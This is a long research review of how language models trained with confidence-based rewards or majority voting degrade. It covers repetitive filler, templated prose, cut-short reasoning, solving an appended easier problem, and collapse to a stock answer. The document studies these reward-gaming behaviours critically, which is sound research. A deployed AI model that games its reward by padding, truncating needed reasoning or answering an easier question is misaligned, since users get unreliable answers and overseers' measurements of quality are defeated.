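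In a third run, the researchers gave each output of Qwen2.5-3B a random reward of 0 or 1, and the outputs also degenerated severely. A random reward cannot favour filler, so degenerate text alone does not prove that a policy has found an exploit. Some of the damage in the entropy runs may have come from repeated updates on a poor signal. But this doesn't easily explain why the 1.5B model ended up with text that scores almost perfectly, or why the 3B model stayed stable when trained on self-certainty with the same settings.

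The researchers who proposed entropy rewards reported large gains. Agarwal and colleagues describe the method as concentrating even more probability on a model's most confident outputs, and found that on a 7B Qwen model it matched or beat reinforcement learning with 60,000 labelled examples. Prabhudesai and colleagues reported improvements on several Qwen and Mistral models. These results are consistent with the failures, because the 3B run would also have looked like a success if it had ended at its peak, and a stronger starting model produces fewer loops for GRPO to reinforce.

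### Whether self-certainty resists filler

Zhao and colleagues argue that self-certainty is a stronger signal than entropy, and cite earlier findings that it is less biased towards long outputs. Both measures compare the next-token distribution with the uniform one, but they take the KL divergence in opposite directions:

$$-H(p_t)=\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,U)-\log|V|,\qquad \text{self-certainty at step } t=\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_t)$$

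Entropy weights each token by its probability, so it mostly reflects how many continuations are plausible. Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally. Nearly all tokens would make no sense at any given point, so self-certainty mostly reflects how low the model sets their probabilities.

Three invented distributions over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens show how much this matters. Each spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other tokens.

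| Likeliest tokens | Probability left for the others | Negated entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 1 in 100 | −0.17 | 4.6 |
| Ten equally likely tokens | 1 in a million | −2.30 | 13.8 |
| One token | 1 in a million | Almost 0 | 13.8 |

The second row could be a point in a proof where ten words are reasonable and the rest are nonsense, and the third could be the middle of a loop. An entropy reward strongly favours the loop, but self-certainty gives both the same score, well above that of the merely likely token in the first row. So a policy trained on self-certainty doesn't necessarily lose reward when it makes a real decision.

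This is only a partial defence, because self-certainty has no upper limit. If the loop left a total probability of one in a billion for the other tokens instead of one in a million, its score would rise to 20.7, again higher than the decision's. Whether loops score higher in practice therefore depends on the probabilities that real models give to tens of thousands of absurd continuations, which can't be worked out from the formula alone.

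Self-certainty did better than entropy in the training runs. The 3B run with self-certainty was steady. On the 1.5B model, self-certainty made outputs shorter and less repetitive, whereas entropy reduced that model's outputs to a single character. Self-certainty also lasted longer than the entropy reward in the comparison by He and colleagues. On the 3B model, it produced longer outputs than training with correct answers did. Zhao and colleagues interpret the extra length as more detailed reasoning. The model's better programming scores support this interpretation, but some of the extra length could still be padding.

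But self-certainty can also fail. When Zhao and colleagues trained on noisy data, such as incomplete questions, the policy could drift towards repetitive text and become more confident in writing problem-like passages than in answering. They say that this usually did little harm to benchmark scores and that models recovered quickly on cleaner data.

They also tried maximising self-certainty directly as a training objective, without GRPO. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Direct optimisation can change the model's parameters to sharpen its next-token distributions regardless of what the text says, whereas GRPO uses the score only to decide which sampled outputs to reinforce. Intuitor's stability therefore comes partly from GRPO as well as from the self-certainty formula.

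### Templated prose in open-ended writing

An essay can become steadily more generic and remain acceptable, whereas a mathematical solution that starts repeating itself will usually be wrong. Wang, Hou and colleagues studied this problem in essays, stories and professional documents in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026). They turned a general model into a writing specialist through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. They then trained the specialist with GRPO for 1,000 updates, where the reward for each output was the average log-probability that a fixed copy of the specialist assigned to it.

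Entropy fell as training went on. In the paper's samples, the trained model's responses could become wordier and rely more on repetitive, high-confidence phrasing. The paper calls this drift towards predictable text "triviality bias".

Their proof considers one step of writing. Let $\pi_s(v)$ be the specialist's fixed probability for token $v$, and let $\pi(v)$ be the policy's. The expected reward is

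$$\sum_{v\in V}\pi(v)\log\pi_s(v)\;\le\;\max_{v\in V}\log\pi_s(v)$$

The left side is a weighted average of the tokens' scores, so it cannot exceed the highest score. The two sides are equal only when the policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring token, or on tokens tied for the highest score. If the specialist assigns four tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, a policy that copies those probabilities gets an average reward of −0.94, while one that always chooses the first token gets −0.36. Matching the specialist's variety therefore lowers the reward, even if all four continuations are equally good.

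The proof leaves out two things that matter in practice. First, choosing the most likely token at each step does not always give the most likely whole text, since an unusual opening can lead to very predictable sentences. Second, with a KL penalty, the best policy keeps some variety. If the specialist is also the reference model, the single-step optimum raises each of the specialist's probabilities to the power $1+1/\beta$ and rescales them. But Wang, Hou and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, which makes the power 1,001. At that optimum the other three tokens in the example would practically disappear, though real training moves only part of the way toward it.

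The proof also does not carry over to entropy or self-certainty. Both depend on the scorer's whole distribution, so with a fixed scorer, the score at a step is the same whichever token the policy picks. That choice affects the reward only through the text that follows, so these measures can still favour templates by leading the policy into predictable contexts.

To counter the bias, Wang, Hou and colleagues add a bonus for tokens that the specialist finds likelier than the general model does. With $\pi_b$ for the general model before fine-tuning, the reward for token $y$ is

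$$\log\pi_s(y)+k\,\big(1-\pi_s(y)\big)^{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi_s(y)+\varepsilon}{\pi_b(y)+\varepsilon}$$

The log-ratio is positive when fine-tuning made the token likelier and negative when it made it less likely. The factor in front acts as a gate, switching the correction off as the specialist approaches certainty. The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the ratio from exploding. The paper uses $k=3$ and $\lambda=2$, which give these rewards for some invented probabilities:

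| Specialist's probability | General model's probability | Uncorrected reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | −1.20 | +1.43 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | −3.00 | −7.85 |

A predictable token keeps its high score, but a less predictable token that is typical of the specialist's writing can now score above zero, which no token could do before. A verbatim loop would therefore still score higher than much ordinary prose, but lower than text with enough of these distinctive tokens.

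The correction does not remove the problem identified by the proof. It changes which token scores highest, but each token's score is still fixed, so the single-step optimum is still to choose the highest-scoring token every time. The paper's appendix argues that the new reward systematically favours variety, but the derivation wrongly assumes that the log-ratio is always positive. For a token like the one in the last row, the correction is a heavy penalty. In the experiments, entropy still fell with the corrected reward, though more slowly.

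The main comparison starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored the outputs, and each result averages three runs.

| Benchmark | Supervised fine-tuning | Plus uncorrected reward | Plus corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench-Write (long texts) | 83.1 | 84.5 | 86.3 |
| HelloBench, open questions | 73.7 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| HelloBench, creative text | 85.8 | 84.7 | 86.4 |
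| WritingBench, academic and engineering | 69.7 | 72.6 | 72.7 |
| WritingBench, literature and arts | 63.1 | 64.6 | 67.8 |
| Mean of all nine scores | 72.3 | 74.2 | 75.9 |

The uncorrected reward beat supervised fine-tuning on eight of the nine measures and accounted for slightly more than half of the total gain. Triviality bias therefore did not cancel the benefits of rewarding confidence, at least over 1,000 updates. However, every GRPO group also included a reference text from the dataset alongside the policy's eight outputs, which gave training some help, so these runs do not test what the reward would do alone.

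The correction helped most in literature and the arts, where formulaic writing should do the most harm. The same pattern appeared when the researchers applied both rewards to DeepWriter-8B, an existing writing model. Its literature score fell from 70.6 to 69.6 with the uncorrected reward and rose to 74.2 with the corrected one. But on two of the other eight measures, the uncorrected reward did slightly better.

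Wang, Hou and colleagues had three large language models pick out the best sentences in 10,000 outputs. The uncorrected reward, log-probability, barely distinguished these sentences from the rest, averaging −1.11 for the best and −1.08 for the others. The corrected reward averaged −0.80 and −0.93. When the researchers took the top-scoring sentences in each text, the uncorrected reward recovered 20.7% of the judges' choices and the corrected one 35.8%, so even the corrected reward missed most of them. Human readers might have chosen different sentences.

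Without the gate, the correction did worse than no correction on seven of the nine writing measures. A reward made of the gated log-ratio alone did even worse, scoring 76.2 on LongBench-Write, compared with 83.1 for supervised fine-tuning. Confidence evidently helps keep the writing coherent, even though it also pulls the policy towards clichés.

In mathematics, where answers are graded against an answer key instead of by judges, the correction added a similar amount. Across six benchmarks, a Qwen model specialised in mathematics averaged 44.1 after supervised fine-tuning, 48.9 with the uncorrected reward and 50.2 with the corrected one. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the averages were 30.9, 31.9 and 33.6. On MATH500 alone, the Qwen model did slightly better without the correction (87.0) than with it (86.4).

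## Cutting the reasoning short

A policy can raise an averaged confidence score by dropping hard text as well as by adding easy text. This is truncation if the problem needed the missing reasoning. Many papers also use "truncated" for an output that hits the length limit before finishing, which is almost the opposite problem and is often fixed by shorter reasoning.

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang and colleagues show three attempts by Qwen3-1.7B to find the remainder when a tenth-degree polynomial is divided by $x^2-1$. The attempts come from different stages of training with negated token entropy as the reward. Before training, the model found the right answer, $-13x+3$, and confirmed it by substituting 1 and −1 for $x$. It then kept reconsidering how to write the answer and hit the length limit before putting it in the required box. After 40 steps, its solution was short and complete. After 80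 steps, its solution was also short, but it added the $x$ terms incorrectly and answered $-5x+3$. Substituting 1 for $x$ would have exposed the error, because the polynomial equals −10 there and $-5x+3$ equals −2.

The step-40 solution left out only pointless doubt. The step-80 solution had no gap in its derivation, but it left out a check that the model used to make and that this problem needed. One output is weak evidence about the whole policy, which solved 70.2% of MATH500 at step 80, down from 74.8% at step 40 but well above the initial 58.7%.

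To find the point where brevity becomes truncation, researchers need to track length and accuracy together. Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026) did this in *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning*, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. They trained it with a penalty on length and no reward for confidence, then tested it on AIME 2024 with a limit of about 16,000 tokens per answer.

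| Training step | Average length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,310 | 25.3% |
| 65 | 8,015 | 25.5% |
| 75 | 6,648 | 23.8% |
| 85 | 4,195 | 18.0% |
| 90 | 954 | 8.3% |
| 125 | 0 | 0% |

The policy's output became 29% shorter with no visible loss of accuracy, but accuracy fell as the output got shorter still. The length at which accuracy starts to fall would differ for other models and problems.

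Shortening outputs can also raise accuracy sharply when the token limit is tight. With about 4,000 tokens per answer, Qwen3-8B at first hit the limit on 98.3% of its AIME attempts and scored 1.25%. The same length penalty raised its score to 42.9%. So when a confidence reward shortens outputs and accuracy rises early on, the policy may just be finishing more answers within the limit. Zhang, Cheng and Chu saw a temporary gain after shuffling the rewards among the outputs, so a reward can raise accuracy for a while without picking out better reasoning.

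### Which passages the reward removes

One of the high-entropy words that Wang, Yu and colleagues found is "wait". Deleting it usually means deleting the check that follows it too, and much of a check is routine arithmetic that scores well. Whether the deletion pays therefore depends on the whole passage. In the earlier worked example, routine tokens had a log-probability of −0.1, decision tokens −1.0, and the solution averaged −0.28. If a share $p$ of a passage's tokens are decisions, its average is

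$$-p-0.1(1-p)=-0.1-0.9p$$

which is below −0.28 whenever $p$ is above 0.2. On these figures, removing a passage raises the score only if more than a fifth of its tokens are decisions. A long mechanical check would survive, while a short passage that questions the method and tries another would not. A policy can also keep such a passage and always take the same branch, which makes the decision tokens predictable without shortening anything.

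Rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to remove these points of uncertainty. Wang, Yu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model for 1,360 steps with an answer key, then compared the 20% of token positions with the highest entropy before and after training. More than 86% were the same.

But most uncertain tokens don't steer the reasoning. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies the tokens that carry the plan of a solution. Most of these planning tokens are among the 30% with the highest entropy, yet fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are planning tokens. The rest often just vary the wording or the calculation. These figures imply that planning tokens make up less than 6% of the text. A policy could therefore raise its confidence considerably by using stock phrasing while keeping its plan intact. However, a confidence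 reward increases just as readily when the policy loses its plans as when it loses variety in wording.

An average also doesn't show when in a solution the model becomes more certain. According to *ERR+* (2026), correct solutions have more frequent and larger drops in entropy than incorrect ones. A large drop has to start from an uncertain token, so uniformly predictable text has none, yet it earns an almost perfect reward for low average entropy. The method in *ERR+* rewards the drops, but only when the final answer is correct. Without that condition, a model could produce the same drops in plausible but wrong solutions.

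### Four rewards on programming problems

Jin and colleagues, who include Intuitor researchers Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song, ran the most detailed study of shortening. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model in the length-penalty table, on 6,753 competitive programming problems. The model wrote 16 outputs of up to 8,192 tokens for each problem, and training used no KL penalty. They tested four confidence rewards, each averaged over the output's tokens: self-certainty, negated token entropy, log-probability, and probability disparity, which is the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest tokens. A comparison run used the same algorithm but rewarded programs that passed tests.

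| Measure | Near the start | Tests, step 100 | Four confidence rewards, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output length in tokens | about 7,300 | about 5,300 | 731–1,049 |
| Density of reasoning words | 12.5 | 11.4 | 4.2–5.3 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 24.5 | 30.6–36.2 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.017–0.030 |

The run with tests also shortened its outputs, by about 27%, but its accuracy improved, so it had become more efficient. The confidence rewards shortened outputs by at least 85%, and the remaining text was more repetitive. A policy can therefore leave out reasoning and add filler in the same output.

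The fall in reasoning words is hard to interpret because Jin and colleagues call the figure a density in one place and a count in others. If it is a density, the number of such words per output fell far more steeply than the figures in the table. If it is a count, the short outputs contained more reasoning words per thousand tokens than the long ones. A density seems more likely, since a dozen such words in 7,300 tokens would be very few for a model that reasons at length.

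On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench v5, the run with tests reached 15.4% accuracy at step 100. The token entropy run peaked slightly higher, at 16.6% at step 30, and the average log-probability run peaked at 15.1% at step 50, but both later declined. The self-certainty run peaked at 15.2% around step 50 and fell to 9.3% by step 200, when its outputs averaged 607 tokens. The benchmark has 279 problems and each model answered every problem four times, so one percentage point is about 11 answers. The early peaks are too close to rank, but the self-certainty run's later fall amounts to about 66 answers.

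Performance also fell in mathematics, which wasn't part of the training. With probability disparity as the reward, the share of AIME 2024 problems that the policy solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 76.7% at step 80 to 60.0% at step 105, a loss of five problems out of 30. This suggests that the policy had stopped sampling some of its successful approaches. At later checkpoints, giving the confidence-trained policies up to 16,000 tokens at test time no longer helped, because they had learned to stop early.

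Programming accuracy fell much less than output length. In a variant of the self-certainty run with less random sampling, outputs averaged about 985 tokens at step 100, but accuracy was 12.8%, compared with a peak of 15.1%. The length-penalised policy had lost two thirds of its AIME accuracy at a similar length. One likely reason, which nobody tested, is that most of the programming problems this small model can solve are easy and need little reasoning.

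At step 105, Jin and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem and compared the confidence scores of the correct and incorrect ones. After training with tests, correct solutions still tended to score higher. After training on confidence, the scores of both correct and incorrect solutions had risen and overlapped more. The reward had become worse at identifying correct programs, while GRPO continued to reinforce the highest-scoring output in each group.

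Training directly on the 279 benchmark problems, without their tests, slowed the collapse, and outputs stayed long until about step 70. Accuracy on those problems still eventually fell from 16% to 10% when self-certainty was the reward, while it stayed at about 14% with token entropy.

### Whether training with tests repairs the damage

If rewarding correctness brings back the missing reasoning, further training can undo the truncation. Jin and colleagues took policies from different points in the confidence runs and trained each for 40 more steps with tests. Training with tests from the beginning gave 15.4%.

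| Reward used first | Switched at step 50 | Switched at step 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| Token entropy | 15.1% | 14.8% |
| Probability disparity | 14.6% | 14.2% |
| Average log-probability | 14.3% | 13.9%, then down to 12.9% |

Switching from self-certainty to tests at step 50 worked nearly as well as using tests throughout. It avoided running tests for the first 50 steps but didn't produce a better model. When the switch came after 105 steps of self-certainty, most of the loss remained.

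Jin and colleagues conclude that training with tests can't restore late checkpoints, but their results support this only for some rewards. The policy trained on token entropy recovered almost completely. Jin and colleagues attribute the failures to lost variety, which is plausible because GRPO has nothing to reinforce when every program in a group fails the tests. But the self-certainty and token entropy policies had almost equally low entropy at step 105, about 0.14 and 0.13, so variety can't be the whole explanation. Forty steps is also a short trial, and length and accuracy were still slowly rising when the probability disparity run ended.

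### Other models

Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison on larger models, and also tried rewarding outputs at random. These are the scores on LiveCodeBench v5.

| Starting model | Tests | Best confidence reward | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 16,000-token limit | 18.5% | 14.5% (probability disparity) | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, 16,000-token limit | 34.6% | 41.5% (self-certainty) | Not run |
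| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, 8,000-token limit | 22.1% | 17.1% (probability disparity) | 15.5%, with a longer limit at test time |

On the 1.5B model, every confidence reward did worse than random scores, so the confidence signal probably did harm beyond that caused by repeated updates. The best evidence in favor of confidence rewards is the 4B result, where self-certainty beat training with tests by seven points and stayed ahead until step 105. But the two were nearly level on a newer version of the benchmark, at 26.3% and 26.5%, and training with tests was slightly ahead on AIME.

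The researchers suggest that a sufficiently capable model can use confidence without collapsing. Size can't be what matters most, because the 7B model is larger than Qwen3-4B and collapsed in much the same way as the 1.5B one. Another possibility is that Qwen3-4B had more unnecessary reasoning to cut. Its outputs did shrink, though less under self-certainty and token entropy than under the other two rewards. If many of its attempts had been reaching the length limit, shorter ones would have scored better, and the gain would have come from cutting reasoning it didn't need. This explanation is an inference from the length-penalty experiments, which used different models and problems.

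### Transitional words in mathematics

Zhang and colleagues looked for the missing reasoning more directly by measuring how often 14 words appeared in MATH500 answers as they trained models on self-certainty. They chose high-entropy words that change the course of an argument: "but", "however", "wait", "suppose", "assume", "if", "let", "check", "unless", "perhaps", "maybe", "might", "alternatively" and "recall".

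| Model and measure | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy | 0.524 | 0.583 | 0.526 | 0.496 | 0.454 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, word frequency | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy | 0.587 | 0.621 | 0.571 | 0.563 | 0.532 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, word frequency | 0.054 | 0.044 | 0.041 | 0.038 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3-4B, accuracy | 0.591 | 0.571 | 0.522 | 0.518 | 0.522 |
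| Qwen3-4B, word frequency | 0.053 | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.044 |

Their explanation is that the models start out underconfident and end up overconfident. At first, revising less lets them put more answers in the box in the required format. Later, they stick with their first approach even when it is wrong. The format counts given earlier for Qwen2.5-3B support the first part of this explanation, since the early gain came almost entirely from better instruction-following.

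The word frequencies fit the second half less well. In Qwen2.5-3B, the frequency dropped most during the first 20 steps, while accuracy was rising. In Qwen3-4B, the frequency stopped falling after step 20, but accuracy fell another five points. So the frequency of these words doesn't reliably measure how much necessary reasoning has been lost. A policy can write "wait" without checking anything, or check its work without using any of the 14 words.

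The pattern also depended on the reward. With token entropy, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 0.591 to 0.788 by step 80, while self-certainty lowered it. The test allowed only 3,072 tokens per answer, and all three printed examples from Qwen3-1.7B before training reached that limit before finishing. Much of the entropy reward's gain could therefore have come from answers finishing within the limit. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, which had specialised mathematics training, improved under all three rewards and was still well above its starting score at step 80. The researchers think its stronger knowledge of the subject let it solve problems with less reconsideration.

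Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model's starting uncertainty determines if it benefits from training on self-certainty. They blended the weights of a base model with those of its instruction-tuned version and trained each blend this way. Blends with a starting entropy of 0.489 or more improved clearly, while the blend at 0.436 and the instruction-tuned model itself, at 0.377, showed little or no gain. Blending also changes much besides entropy, including how well a model already follows the answer format.

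He and colleagues object that entropy can't predict when these rewards will help. In their runs, base models started with higher entropy than their fine-tuned versions but did worse and collapsed sooner. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Zhang and colleagues were explaining which models gain at the start, when a base model with poor formatting has more to gain, while He and colleagues were asking which models last. He and colleagues also used majority voting as the reward, which doesn't reward predictable tokens. Under majority voting on mathematics, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B stayed stable throughout training. The same model lost most of its output within 100 steps in the programming study, where both the reward and the task were different.

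### Why outputs shrink in some runs and grow in others

Averaged rewards have lengthened outputs in some studies and shortened them in others. Zhao and colleagues saw longer outputs with average log-probability and with token entropy, and He and colleagues saw repetitive padding with both. Jin and colleagues used the same two formulas and saw outputs shrink by more than 85%. Since the formulas allow either outcome, the difference must come from what each policy was already writing and how training proceeded.

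Initial length probably partly explains why models in the programming runs cut their reasoning short instead of adding filler. Padding an output of $n$ tokens up to a limit of $L$ closes a share $(L-n)/L$ of the gap between the output's average score and the filler's. The programming runs started at about 7,300 tokens with a limit of 8,192, so padding could close only 11% of the gap. For a hypothetical base model that starts at 500 tokens with a limit of 7,168, it could close 93%. The contrast should hold for any model that starts with short answers. A model trained to reason at length also writes plenty of uncertain text that it can drop, and some of its 16 attempts will contain less of this text than others, so GRPO can reinforce those attempts. No experiment has varied initial length while keeping everything else fixed, so this explanation remains an inference.

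The task may also affect output length. A programming answer ends in code, which is full of predictable fragments, and a policy that goes straight to the code skips the uncertain discussion before it. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's outputs shrank even though it isn't a long-reasoning model and presumably started with shorter ones, which gives this idea some support. But mathematical answers also contain many predictable formulas, and no study has trained the same model with the same reward on both tasks.

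Neither explanation accounts for the difference between two runs on Qwen2.5-3B. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model on the MATH problems with token entropy as the reward, its outputs tended to get longer. Zhang and colleagues used the same model, problems and reward, but their run collapsed before step 40. They describe such collapses as a sudden, drastic drop in length together with extremely large gradients, which means that the updates to the model's parameters had become unstable. The collapse may have been a numerical failure in which the policy never learned to exploit the reward, so it isn't clear evidence of truncation.

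The programming study's own results conflict. In the main results, outputs under all four rewards were around 1,000 tokens or shorter by step 100, with 16 outputs per problem. In an appendix, runs with the same settings that used token entropy, average log-probability or probability disparity as the reward ended with outputs near the 8,192-token limit, between steps 150 and 170. With eight or 12 outputs per problem, the same three rewards led to short outputs. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of outputs but don't reconcile the appendix with the main results.

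Timing could reconcile them. Outputs may first shrink, as the policy drops its uncertain reasoning, and then grow, once the remaining text is so predictable that padding is the easiest way left to raise the average. The default runs would then be short at step 100 and long by step 150. The runs with fewer outputs may have stopped before this growth began. For self-certainty, they stopped at 70 and 80 steps. When training made three passes over each batch of outputs instead of one, outputs under token entropy and probability disparity reached the length limit by about step 100 or sooner, as would be expected if they went through the same stages faster. However, outputs under average log-probability ended short.

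The accuracy figures also fit this account. The three long policies still solved 13.3% to 13.9% of the programming problems, which they couldn't have done if their answers contained only repeated text. They probably wrote a usable program and then filled the remaining space. The published descriptions don't include samples of these outputs, so the order and contents are guesses.

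## Solving an easier problem instead of the one set

Substitution means that a model works on an easier problem, either instead of the one it was set or in addition to it. The text can be complete, fluent and correct but answer a different question from the one asked.

Solving an easier problem takes three forms, which one competition problem can illustrate. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) shows a model's responses to the question of how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5. The answer is 8.

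| Form | What the output does | Observed under a confidence reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Easier restatement | Counts all the perfect squares below 2023 and answers 44 | No documented case |
| Appended problem | Answers 8, then works out 15% of 80 | Yes |
| Stock answer | Answers 1, as it does to every other problem | No, only under majority voting |

### Easier restatements

No one seems to have documented a policy learning to restate problems in an easier form because of a confidence reward. When He and colleagues compared five rewards, the failures they found were gradual decline, excessive brevity and repetition. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) summarises the failures reported in training without labels. Its list includes collapse, reinforcement of a model's existing preferences, and loss of the correct answer when the majority is wrong, but not easier restatements.

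The formulas would reward it, though. In the earlier worked example, an output that solved only the easy problem had an average log-probability of −0.05 and a total of −10, compared with −0.28 and −84 for the honest solution. Misstating the problem does carry a penalty, because the original wording is in the prompt and the scorer assigns a faithful copy high probability. But if leaving out a condition takes one token with a log-probability of −8, the average falls only to −0.09 and the total to −18, which are still much better than the honest solution's scores. Token entropy and self-certainty don't impose even this penalty, since they don't depend on which token the sampler draws.

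The main obstacle may be that such slips are rare. A token with a log-probability of −8 has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being sampled. Zhao and colleagues sampled 896 outputs per step, so a slip this unlikely would appear about once every three steps, leaving GRPO little to reinforce. Copying a condition correctly and then ignoring it requires no improbable token, so it is probably more common.

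The absence of reports is weak evidence that models don't solve easier problems than the ones set, because the usual measurements wouldn't detect it. Jin and colleagues tracked ten quantities during training, including accuracy, length, reasoning words, repetition and several kinds of confidence. A policy that started dropping conditions from problems would become more confident and less accurate, but so would one that became more confident in ordinary mistakes. To tell them apart, someone would have to read the outputs and check which problem each one solves.

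One example is the wrong program with the duplicated planning step, which Qwen2.5-3B wrote after 30 steps of training on self-certainty. The task is to load a row of boxes into trucks in order, with the same number in each truck, and find the largest possible difference in weight between two trucks. The model planned to compare the heaviest boxes with the lightest, ignoring their order, and allowed the last truck to be partly empty, which made it a different and simpler problem. The correct program from step 40 added up consecutive boxes and skipped any truck size that didn't divide the row evenly.

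The model probably misread the problem here rather than exploiting the reward. The error disappeared with further training, and the reward never scored this programming answer because the model was training on mathematics.

### Appended problems

Researchers have observed only one form of substitution under a confidence reward, in which the model appends a second problem. Zhao and colleagues saw this when they used a frozen scorer, and their experiments with larger models suggest where the behavior comes from.

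Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B would solve the set problem and then go on to an unrelated one. Zhao and colleagues trained it on self-certainty with an updated scorer, using the recipe that had worked for smaller models. The behavior became more pronounced as training progressed, and they describe the result as a severe collapse at the very start of training.

The initial habit likely comes from the base model's training. The model has learned to continue documents, and in a textbook or problem set, the text after a solution is often another problem. GRPO can therefore reinforce this form of substitution from the start.

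It is less clear that the reward caused the habit to grow. Zhao and colleagues don't report whether outputs with a second problem had higher self-certainty in this run. If the second problem was easier, it would probably have raised average self-certainty, but noisy updates can also make a bad habit worse. Their 3B model degenerated when trained with random rewards, which gave it no signal to exploit.

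They stopped the collapse by simplifying the system prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling more outputs per problem. Their list of settings includes other changes.

| Setting | 1.5B and 3B models | 7B and 14B models |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.000003 | 0.000001 |
| Outputs per problem | 7 | 14 |
| Problems per update | 128 | 64 |
| Strength of KL penalty | 0.0005 | 0.01 |

The paper's text gives sixteen outputs per problem for the larger models and a KL penalty of 0.005 for the smaller ones. With the new settings, training was smooth. The 7B model reached 0.750 on MATH500 and 0.873 on GSM8K, compared with 0.750 and 0.829 when trained with correct answers.

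Nobody knows which change mattered most, because Zhao and colleagues made them all at once in what they call a first, untuned trial. They expected the prompt to have a strong effect, since it is the only instruction the model receives during this training. They instructed the 3B model to reason first, put its answer in a box and then stop immediately, but asked the larger models only for a step-by-step solution. If the larger models' prompt made them less likely to add a second problem from the start, GRPO had fewer examples of this to reinforce.

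Zhao and colleagues also report that the higher learning rate made the 7B model deteriorate after a brief improvement, while the lower rate prevented this. They don't say whether the deterioration involved extra problems.

The larger group is the least obvious part of the remedy, because more samples give GRPO more opportunities to reinforce the habit. If 5% of outputs contain a second problem, a group of seven will include at least one such output 30% of the time, and a group of 16 will do so 56% of the time. But more samples also make the group's mean and spread less noisy, which may matter more. On the 3B model, doubling the group from seven to 14 raised the MATH500 score from 0.612 to 0.644.

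### Why an appended problem is harder to spot than a loop

A loop is easy to recognise because it repeats the same words. A check for repeated phrases will usually miss an appended problem, which has new sentences, a sensible structure and often a correct answer. Someone who reads only the last few lines will see competent mathematics. Even if the policy appends the same problem every time, a check that examines each output separately won't find the repetition.

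The extra problem can also cause grading errors. He et al., like many others, take an output's answer from a marked box, but this rule is ambiguous when there are two boxes. In the perfect-squares example, a program that reads the first box gets 8 and marks the output correct, while one that reads the last box gets 12, the answer to the percentage question, and marks it wrong. The confidence reward is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the extracted answer.

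A sudden fall in measured accuracy can therefore mean either that the policy has stopped solving the set problem, or that it still solves it but then obscures the answer by adding a second problem. Grading only the text before the second problem would distinguish these cases.

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.553 on GSM8K, well below the smaller 3B model's 0.673, although it did better than the 3B model on MATH500. Answering unrelated problems could have contributed to its low GSM8K score. Differences in the prompts could also explain it, and Zhao and colleagues don't break down the errors.

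### Questions the model can't answer

A policy may be especially likely to substitute an easier problem when it can't find an answer to the one set. This may be why, in the runs on incomplete questions described earlier, the policy could become more confident in writing problem-like text than in answering. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often this happened or give sample outputs for these runs.

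Rewarding confidence can lead a model to solve an easier problem, because GRPO reinforces the most confident output even when no output can be right. For example, a question might ask for the area of "the triangle shown" but come without the picture. The model might note in one output that information is missing, and in another invent sides of 3, 4 and 5 and calculate an area of 6. The second output answers an easy, familiar question instead of the impossible one, and the reward doesn't penalise the invented sides.

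The same pressure could apply to complete questions that are too hard for the model. Zhao and colleagues describe the questions as unsolvable for the model and warn more generally that training can collapse when a model lacks the necessary knowledge. It isn't known whether the problem-like text came before an answer or replaced it, so this observation can't be firmly assigned to either of the first two forms.

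### Stock answers under majority voting

The clearest cases of models giving a stock answer come from training with majority voting, which rewards agreement between samples instead of confidence in tokens. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on about 17,000 competition problems, with 32 outputs per problem.

Accuracy on three other competition sets roughly doubled at first, then peaked after 400 to 600 steps. Later, the reward jumped while accuracy collapsed. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every prompt with incoherent text around a boxed 1. Its entire response to the perfect-squares problem was the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1.

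Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same response to every problem earns the maximum reward. Always giving the right answer to the perfect-squares problem, 8, would earn just as much, so the reward doesn't favour the stock answer. They suggest that when problems are hard, giving one answer to all of them is easier to learn than mathematics. Their finding that the policy didn't collapse within three passes when trained only on the easiest third of the problems supports this.

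Once most outputs give the stock answer, voting penalizes any other answer, even a correct one. Shafayat and colleagues used an algorithm that compares each output's reward with the average of the others in its group. If 31 of 32 outputs give the stock answer of 1 and the other is correct, the correct output gets an advantage of −1 and each of the others gets about +0.03, ignoring a small KL penalty. If all 32 answer 1, the vote provides no training signal.

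This outcome also falls outside the sharpening theorem of He and colleagues, which assumes that the majority answer to each problem never changes. It is hardly plausible that 1 was the majority answer to every problem at the start.

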